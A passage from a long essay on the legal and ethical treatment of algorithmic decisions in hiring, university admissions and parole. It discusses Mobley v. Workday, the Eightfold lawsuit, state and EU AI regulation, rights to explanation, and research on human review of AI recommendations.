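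In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim. Workday had argued that there was no common policy because its customers chose whether to turn on the AI features and how to use the results. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin found that Mobley had adequately alleged a "unified policy", namely Workday's use of AI to score, sort, rank or screen people. Whether that system disadvantaged older applicants could be decided for the whole group, even if some employers paid more attention to the scores than others.

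She supported this with a passage from *Dukes*, in which the Supreme Court had said that if an employer used a biased test, everyone the test might have harmed could sue together. The passage helped applicants challenge a model, even though the decision had protected Wal-Mart's scattered managers.

Lin also explained that Workday would not be responsible if an employer alone had selected the criteria and the software merely applied them. In that case, Workday would be no different from a spreadsheet that the employer had sorted by age. An employer that writes down exactly what the software should look for therefore takes on more of the responsibility, while one that lets the software determine who is suitable may share it with the vendor.

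Lin's order left open whether Workday had a "unified policy." At that stage she had to decide only whether Mobley's allegations were substantial enough to notify other applicants, and she said Workday could later present evidence that its AI didn't work in a unified way.

Workday lost several more arguments in 2026. In March, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate impact claims (HR Dive, 2026), though two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite. In June, she allowed applicants from outside California to bring claims under that state's law because they alleged that Workday had designed and run the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law a vendor can be directly liable for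 what it does on an employer's behalf. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The June ruling also let one applicant, who has asthma and has survived cancer, argue that hiring tools can detect illness from gaps in employment or patterns of medical leave. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* points out that Workday had challenged only her right to add this theory to the case, so the judge didn't rule on its merits. The case may also involve a proxy for race, because Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

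In September the applicants asked Lin to certify class actions over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

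That last comparison would matter if proper data confirmed it, but applicants' recollections can't show whether rejection rates differed. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to prove

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that a model should make a case like this easier than one about human managers. A manager can deny a bias or be unaware of it. But people building a model have to choose the outcome it predicts, its inputs and its training examples. Each choice can introduce discrimination, and investigators can examine each one separately.

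Suppose an employer trains a model to predict managers' performance reviews, and it recommends few women. Investigators could train a second model to predict sales instead. If that model recommends many more women who sell just as much, the reviews are probably the problem, and the employer would have difficulty defending its decision to train on them. Investigators could also calculate how many sales the employer would lose by choosing women more often, a trade-off that a court has to guess at when human managers make the decisions.

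Kleinberg and his co-authors say their argument holds only if institutions keep the data and models and investigators can get them. Critics reply that vendors' secrecy usually prevents this. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for instance, held in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that a judge could consider a risk score when sentencing a man even though the vendor wouldn't reveal how it weighted the factors.

*Mobley* offers the critics more recent support. In May 2025 the applicants asked for the group membership data that Workday had used to check its models for bias. Workday said "no such data exists", and the magistrate judge accepted this in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), an order from the same court. A year later she declined to make Workday hand over data from its bias testing. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client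 privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, covered the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to advise the company.

She also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) attributes her decision almost entirely to contracts under which customers own their data. The applicants had already subpoenaed some of those customers, who told them to ask Workday. Workday now points out that the applicants' expert didn't analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained doesn't include it.

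Applicants may not know whose model scored them. In its *Notice of Tentative Ruling*, the court accepted that revealing Workday's customer list could harm the company, so people wanting to join the case would have to enter the names of employers they had applied to.

So the optimists have been right about the legal theory but, so far, too hopeful about the evidence. The magistrate did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools in its hiring. PYMNTS, summarizing an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, says Workday also had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits, while the law firm Houston Harbaugh says privilege protected the testing data, code and results. Both may be right if counsel's selection of the data was privileged but the raw records weren't.

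Discrimination is harder to prove when a model is secret than when it is merely hard to interpret. With access to a hiring model, an applicant can change the names on 1,000 résumés and count how many decisions change, without understanding the model's weights. The test requires the version that made the original decisions, though. If a vendor updates its system every few months and deletes the old versions, an applicant who sues two years later may be testing the wrong model.

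### Scores that applicants never saw

Another lawsuit does not depend on proving bias. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and Chevron. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) says they accuse the company of collecting data about applicants from social media and other online sources, and of selling employers tools to rank the applicants. According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the company labeled people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert".

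The applicants suing Eightfold rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets people see and correct reports that companies compile about them for employers. If the Act applies, the applicants need to show only that Eightfold failed to follow the Act's procedures. The National Law Review puts the damages at $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so the minimum for a million applicants would be $100 million.

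Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates chose to share or customers provided. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports Eightfold's argument that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency. If that argument fails, keeping an applicant's score secret could become a legal risk in itself. "Team player" is close to what a hiring manager means by "a better fit", but this Act has never required the manager to show anyone her notes.

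### Washington withdraws from one theory and pursues another

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* says the order directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, to stop using the theory. The EEOC, which had earlier filed a brief in *Mobley*, has since told its staff to close investigations that rested on disparate impact alone.

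An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue, and Lin has continued to allow disparate impact claims in *Mobley* since this order was issued. But few applicants can pay for a statistical study of a hiring model, so losing the agency's investigators matters most in cases where the evidence is hardest to get.

For universities, by contrast, the risk is an accusation of disparate treatment, an area where the federal government has become much more active. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private plaintiffs have been unable to bring disparate impact suits under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers institutions that take federal money. The Justice Department repealed its own Title VI disparate impact regulations in December 2025.

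In August 2025 the president ordered the Education Department to collect more admissions data. The department designed a survey in which colleges would report the grades and test scores of applicants, admitted students and enrolled students, broken down by race and sex. In October the administration offered nine universities better access to federal money if they signed a "Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education". Universities that signed would have to base admissions on objective criteria published on their websites, and publish data on the applicants they accepted and rejected. MIT was the first to refuse, and most of the others then refused too.

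These demands increase the legal risk of leaving admissions criteria unwritten. The data might show that admitted students from one group had lower test scores than those from another. The gap could reflect illegal preferences, or it could reflect essays, hardship and unusual talent, which the data don't include. A university that never wrote down how it weighs these factors will have trouble proving that they explain the gap. But publishing a formula gives opponents something specific to challenge, as happened at Michigan in 2003.

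Parole boards and public funders are also bound by the Constitution, under which a racial disparity generally doesn't prove discrimination without further evidence of intent. A written prompt can help supply that evidence, as it did in the National Endowment for the Humanities case, where the judge treated ChatGPT's answers as the officials' own.

### State and European rules

There is no federal law on AI in hiring, so states and cities have written their own. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* reports that the most comprehensive AI bill in Congress, still a draft, would leave states free to regulate AI in employment. Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026) describes the rules in New York City, Illinois and Connecticut, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) covers Colorado's.

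| Place | In force from | Main rule for employers |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | July 2023 (enforcement) | Independent bias audit every year, with notice to applicants |
| California | October 2025 | Ordinary discrimination law covers automated tools; keep the data for four years |
| Illinois | January 2026 | No use of AI that has a discriminatory effect |
| Connecticut | October 2026 | Using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim |
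| Colorado | January 2027 | Notice that a tool is in use, an explanation after a refusal, and human review where commercially reasonable |

New York City's law comes closest to requiring the test that Kleinberg and his co-authors wanted, but the state comptroller found in December 2025 that the city's enforcement had been "ineffective". The law's audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so an audit wouldn't have tested Mobley's main claim.

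Colorado's original law, passed in 2024, was much stricter. It would have required employers to assess their systems' impact and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law also covers education, but it doesn't require anyone to reveal model weights or trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the original law and could still try to block this one. The privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticizes the new law for exempting many industries and letting only the attorney general enforce it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that firms may do the impact assessments anyway. In discrimination suits under state law, Colorado will divide liability between vendor and employer according to fault, so each has a reason to keep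 evidence that it took care.

The European Union's AI Act requires more of AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include those used for university admissions, recruitment and some predictions of reoffending, but not research grants. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. They must also document what a system is designed to optimize and how much its parameters matter. This is close to writing the criteria down, though the document goes to regulators, not applicants. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and admissions.

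### What a cautious lawyer advises

A lawyer will usually advise an employer to write a criterion down if the employer can show that it predicts good work. If a company found that its best technicians had passed a wiring test, it would want that evidence on file before anyone sued. Writing the criterion down matters more if the company plans to use AI, because the model will leave a record anyway, and a reason written beforehand is more convincing than one that lawyers supply later. CDF Labor Law also warns that if an employer hasn't kept data on a tool's effects, a court or agency may infer that the effects were bad.

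The advice changes when a criterion is hard to defend. In the earlier example, the managers' dislike of gaps in a work history hurts mothers. A good lawyer would tell the company to drop that criterion, but the company can do so only if it knows the managers are using it. The study that would reveal this could become evidence for every woman the managers have already turned down, so some lawyers will advise against doing the study.

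Maatman and colleagues, who represent employers, recommend that companies have their lawyers direct bias testing so that privilege protects it. This is much better than no testing. But Workday, in a statement that Houston Harbaugh quotes, said it had restricted access to its tests to people who needed them to give legal advice. Engineers who don't see the results may find it harder to fix the model, and applicants can't learn whether anyone has fixed it. Privilege can also work against the company, because Connecticut's civil rights commission may consider anti-bias testing when it judges a complaint, and a company that wants credit for its tests will probably have to disclose them.

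Legal caution and fairness conflict most when a model is imperfect but better than the people it would replace. In the earlier example, the model that accepted people at its predicted rates had less than half the panel's gap. Suppose the employer's bias is spread across managers in a hundred offices. Under *Dukes*, applicants would struggle to sue together over the managers' larger gap, while *Mobley* suggests they could do so over the model's smaller one. A lawyer whose job is to prevent lawsuits might reasonably recommend keeping the managers, although group B would be better off with the model.

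However, the managers may not be safe for long. Once the employer finds that the model chooses equally good workers with less harm to group B, applicants can cite it as the alternative that the employer refused to adopt. The employer could avoid creating that evidence by never building the model. Legislators could weaken the incentive to avoid building it by guaranteeing employers legal credit for replacing a practice with one they can show is fairer, and by requiring them to keep the data that would prove it. Connecticut leaves any such credit to its commission's discretion, so an employer can't count on it when deciding whether to test a model.

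## What people judged by unwritten criteria are owed

People rejected by a model can object that the decision wasn't legitimate, even if the model is fairer than the managers it replaces and may satisfy a judge. They might mean that the institution had no authority to decide this way, that it gave them no reasons they could contest, or that the public doesn't accept such a process. An institution can answer one of these objections and still face another. Louisiana's legislature had the authority to limit parole to prisoners with low risk scores, but Calvin Alexander never got a hearing where he could dispute his score. Chapel Hill's admissions office presumably had the authority to score essays by computer, but many parents were angry when they found out.

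Human decisions can fail the same tests. A manager who tells a finalist that someone else was "a better fit" gives her nothing to contest, so anyone who demands reasons for a model's decisions should demand them for the manager's too.

### Whether deciders may hand over their discretion

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that power over others must serve a good purpose, follow fair procedures, and be held by the right people. Those people need the community's authorisation, because using power wisely doesn't give anyone a right to it. Lazar wants a record that traces each decision back to the public through everyone who shaped it.

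People who turn a law into software can change the law, and Lazar notes that governments often give this work to subcontractors who have no authority to change it. Officials can also change the law this way. Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare overpayments by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earned $26,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six, when she earned nothing. The software would count $1,000 of income in every fortnight and bill her for benefits she was entitled to. The government later accepted that such debts were unlawful.

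In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a US federal appeals court held that agency officials can usually delegate decisions to subordinates, but need clear authority from Congress to delegate them to outsiders. A parole board that sets a model's standard and can change it is using a tool, but if a vendor decides what the model predicts and how much each fact counts, the board has come close to delegating the decision to an outsider.

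The argument against handing discretion to AI is that legislatures give it to named people because they want those people's judgment and want to be able to replace them. After New York's governor appointed six new parole commissioners, a model trained to imitate the old board's decisions would have kept applying the old board's standard. If a model is instead trained to predict an outcome or prompted with instructions, whoever chooses the outcome or writes the instructions sets much of the policy.

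Commissioners also share their power informally. In California, a psychologist's risk rating was the strongest predictor of parole, although the law doesn't authorise psychologists to decide who goes free. If relying heavily on a score improperly transfers authority, relying that heavily on a psychologist may do so too.

Authority doesn't always require a human decision, so a general ban on delegation would be too broad. When the federal parole board passed routine cases to examiners in the 1970s, it still set the standard, because it controlled the grid they followed. A legislature can also authorise a model directly, as Louisiana did. And in Dworkin's example, a sergeant ordered to take any five men could presumably let software pick them, because the lieutenant doesn't care how he chooses. But the people who hold authority must know what standard the model applies and be able to change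 it, which is hard if the standard is unwritten.

### Two arguments for explanations

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan how to meet them and challenge mistakes, and they can't do any of this without knowing the rules. Her argument covers human bureaucracies as well as algorithms, and one of her main examples is the man in Kafka's *The Trial* who never learns what he is accused of.

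Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red". Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that someone in the same position whose father wasn't a lawyer would have had some evidence of unfairness, but wouldn't have known what the test was supposed to measure or why that mattered for the job. She concludes that employers who come under suspicion owe people reasons, and that institutions should give people free access to experts who can help them use those reasons, much as caseworkers help welfare claimants.

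In the explanation she has in mind, the institution describes its rules in outline, says why they are appropriate and tells people what generally helps someone meet them. It doesn't have to reveal anyone's private motives or every step of a calculation. For example, an admissions office could say that it values long commitment and counts paid work, even if its readers can't explain exactly how they recognise commitment.

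Lazar thinks institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, because citizens can't hold officials to any limits or withdraw their consent if they can't find out how officials use their power. He compares a community governed by an inscrutable model to a person who makes every decision by horoscope. The decisions may turn out well, but that person controls their own life less than someone who understands the reasons for their decisions.

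These two arguments conflict when an institution keeps its criteria secret to prevent gaming. Lazar would let it explain itself in confidence to the public's representatives, as an army might explain its use of AI to a legislature without telling the enemy. A university could then show its prompt to a regulator and hide it from applicants. That wouldn't satisfy Vredenburgh, because a fourteen-year-old can't plan to meet a secret criterion.

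A common objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would take a drug that works even if nobody knows why. Lazar replies that researchers can test drugs in trials and that a doctor usually wants what the patient wants. But employers and applicants often want different things, and nobody sees how most rejected applicants would have done. He also rejects the objection that people can't explain their decisions either. An institution can say what evidence it used, what procedure it followed and whether it treated similar cases alike without access to anyone's thoughts.

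*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one. This includes explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. Vredenburgh partly agrees, saying that explanations can be too burdensome and achieve little without a right of appeal. A prisoner who learns exactly why the board refused him, but can't ask anyone to reconsider, gains some understanding and perhaps advice for next time.

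### How little a parole board has to say

American constitutional law requires much less than Vredenburgh does. In *Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex* (1979), the US Supreme Court considered a parole board that interviewed prisoners and told those it refused why they weren't ready. A lower court had ordered the board to hold a full hearing for every eligible prisoner and to state the facts it relied on. The Supreme Court reversed that order, holding that it was enough for the board to hear the prisoner and tell him "in what respects he falls short of qualifying for parole".

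Chief Justice Burger wrote that parole involves an "equity" type of judgment "that cannot always be articulated in traditional findings". He also worried that states might abandon parole, as Maine had recently done, if courts made it too burdensome. Three dissenting justices would have required the parole board to give the essential facts behind each refusal.

The majority distinguished between a parolee who loses his freedom when the board sends him back to prison and a prisoner who hopes for parole but doesn't get it. It accepted that Nebraska's prisoners had a protected interest in parole, but only because the statute said the board "shall" release them unless one of four reasons applied. Justice Powell thought any parole system with general standards creates such an interest, because prisoners reasonably expect the board to apply those standards fairly.

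California's statute requires the board to "normally" grant parole, which creates a similar expectation. But in *Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011) the Supreme Court held that the federal Constitution entitles California's prisoners only to a chance to speak and a statement of reasons. California chooses to go further by making hearing transcripts public.

*Greenholtz* protects tacit criteria, but its reasoning doesn't transfer easily to a model. Burger's opinion relied on commissioners' experience and personal observation. A parole board that uses an outcome model can list the model's inputs and target, so it can't claim that they are impossible to put into words, though it might still say that a vendor won't let it disclose them.

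### A secret score and a phone contract

Eric Loomis was sentenced for fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes how software called COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the rating, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision. The software's developer, Northpointe, treated the weights it gave each factor as a trade secret.

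The court upheld the sentence, noting that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers about his record. But it ruled that judges may not use such a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report must also carry a warning to the judge that the weights are secret, that some studies have raised concerns about race and that nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

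Loomis's complaint also applied partly to the judge, who never said how much weight he gave the crime relative to the criminal record. But Northpointe had the software's weights and could have disclosed them, while the judge may not have known his own. A defence expert with access to the software could also have changed one answer to see whether it affected the score. The court's safeguards gave Loomis more reasons from the judge but no way to test the score.

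The EU Court of Justice required more in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case concerned a woman who couldn't get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, the credit company told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit.

The court held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles the company had applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation and use it to challenge the result, so neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score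 workings, top EU court says* (2025).

This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Under this rule, a European manager who rejects someone on instinct owes that person less than one who lets software decide. That may encourage institutions to add a person at the end of the process to avoid the rule, though the court has made this harder. Mondaq reports that in a 2023 case about the credit company SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it.

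### What a university could tell a rejected applicant

Suppose a university rejects an applicant who worked in her family's shop and has an empty activities list. The explanation it could give her depends on who or what made the decision.

| Decider | Explanation the university could give | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions reader | Her activities seemed thin | Whether that was the reader's real reason |
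| Imitation model | The office has seldom admitted people with similar files | Whether the office had a good reason |
| Outcome model | Students with similar records have often left without a degree | Why graduation should outweigh the university's other aims |
| Prompted model | Her file didn't meet a criterion in the prompt | Whether that criterion decided the result |

None of these explanations is complete. The imitation model's is the weakest, because she asked for a reason and it gives her a forecast of what the office would have done. She can dispute the outcome model's explanation by arguing that her record differs from other students' or that the university has chosen the wrong aim. The prompted model's explanation could be the easiest to understand but, like the reader's, it may leave out what influenced the decision.

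Lazar would also want to know whether a small change in the data, or a different model that was equally accurate, would have reversed the decision. When Lee and colleagues changed the training data, some applicants' rankings shifted. An honest explanation to those applicants would be that the model couldn't reliably place them. If the university sometimes gave the same file to two readers, it could tell applicants something similar about its readers' reliability.

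### Whether an employer owes as much as a parole board

Lazar distinguishes three kinds of institutional power: power exercised in the public's name, on its behalf, and by its leave. Parole boards and government research funders act in the public's name. An ordinary employer mostly acts by the public's leave, meaning society lets it choose its own staff within the law. Lazar thinks such an employer must still be able to show that it has permission to act, but may not have to follow the same procedures as a public body.

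For Vredenburgh, what an institution owes people depends more on whether they can avoid it and how much they stand to lose than on who owns it. She would require the clearest explanations where an institution imposes harms or withholds entitlements. For benefits such as a job, the stakes of one application are usually lower, and the requirement is that applicants understand the rules about equally well. By this standard, a parole board owes a prisoner a fairly specific explanation, while an employer can often give a general one. A selective university might not have to explain each rejection, but it falls short if private consultants know its criteria and the young woman from the family shop doesn't.

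An employer's duty should grow if it shares a model with others. Suppose someone applies for 20 jobs and has a 5% chance of getting each one. If the employers decide independently, her chance of at least one offer is about 64%. If they all rely on one model that always gives the same result for her, her chance is still 5%. The shared model then nearly determines whether she can work in that field at all, so its vendor should owe her much more than a single manager does.

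### How applicants see algorithms

In *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) compared people's reactions to identical personnel decisions when they believed either an algorithm or a person had made them. Across four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a field experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation, participants considered the algorithm less fair. They thought it reduced people to what it could measure and ignored qualities and circumstances that need interpretation, which Newman and colleagues call reductionism, so they assumed it used less accurate information.

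University admissions can produce the opposite result. In *Implications of AI (Un-)Fairness in Higher Education Admissions*, Marcinkowski, Kieslich and colleagues (2020) surveyed 304 students at a German university, who rated algorithmic admissions as fairer than human ones in both procedure and outcome. German universities have long filled many restricted courses largely by school grades, so these students may not have expected anyone to consider their life story. Americans used to holistic review might feel they were losing more.

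People can also think an algorithm is more even-handed and still not want it to decide. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions and 7% favoured it. Yet 47% thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants the same way, and only 15% thought it would be worse.

Applicants' behavior when a job is at stake may be better evidence than their survey answers. When Jabarian and Henkel offered applicants a choice of interviewer, most picked the AI, though they may have known that a person would make the decision. But many of Avery and colleagues' applicants dropped out rather than record answers alone. People seem to care about how an AI system treats them, as well as whether they are dealing with one.

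Most of the opinion studies asked about "an algorithm" or "AI" without saying whether it copied past decisions, predicted an outcome or followed a prompt. The complaint about reductionism fits a score built from coded facts, such as Louisiana's, better than a language model that reads a whole file. It could still apply if applicants don't believe the model understands what it reads. A fair comparison would also tell participants how human deciders perform, because few people would be as comfortable with parole hearings if they knew how much the outcome depended on the commissioner.

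Broad acceptance can be a poor guide to whether a process is fair. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) asked online workers about an algorithm that granted a valuable qualification, and found that people thought it fairer when it had decided in their favour. This effect could outweigh that of learning that the algorithm was biased against certain groups. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) found that people were less outraged by sexist hiring when an algorithm was responsible, partly because they didn't think it was prejudiced. An employer could therefore reduce complaints by automating a bias it ought to remove.

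### A person who signs off

Many institutions try to pass all three tests by having a model recommend a decision and a person approve it. The person has the authority, can give reasons and reassures the public. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes this arrangement as the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys some 40 such policies and concludes that people generally can't do the oversight the policies require. Requiring it then gives a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors escape blame for a bad system. At the National Endowment for the Humanities, for instance, cancellation notices went out under the name of an acting chair who didn't know anyone had used ChatGPT.

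Recent evidence on hiring supports Green. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants followed its preference up to 90% of the time.

Other reviewers have been more independent. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania whose software had miscalculated some families' risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a wrong score than a right one, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could consult other information about the family. The admissions officers in Lee and colleagues' study had whole files to read, and which of two scores they saw barely influenced them.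 Reviewers probably do better when they have their own evidence and time to use it. A referee who spends five minutes approving an AI-drafted unemployment ruling may not have either.

The share of recommendations that reviewers reject doesn't show whether they reject the right ones. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and two reviewers each reverse 10% of the total. If the first reverses exactly the 100 wrong ones, no errors remain. If the second reverses 100 at random, that corrects about 10 errors and introduces about 90, leaving about 180.

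An institution could tell these reviewers apart by adding deliberately wrong recommendations to their work, if it corrected the errors before they affected anyone. Green would require such evidence before a government agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show that its reviewers can do what it expects of them, then win approval through a democratic review. This process would address authority as well as accuracy, and it would require the agency to state the algorithm's purpose. A private employer has no electorate, so its applicants would have to rely on regulators, or on a union if they have one.
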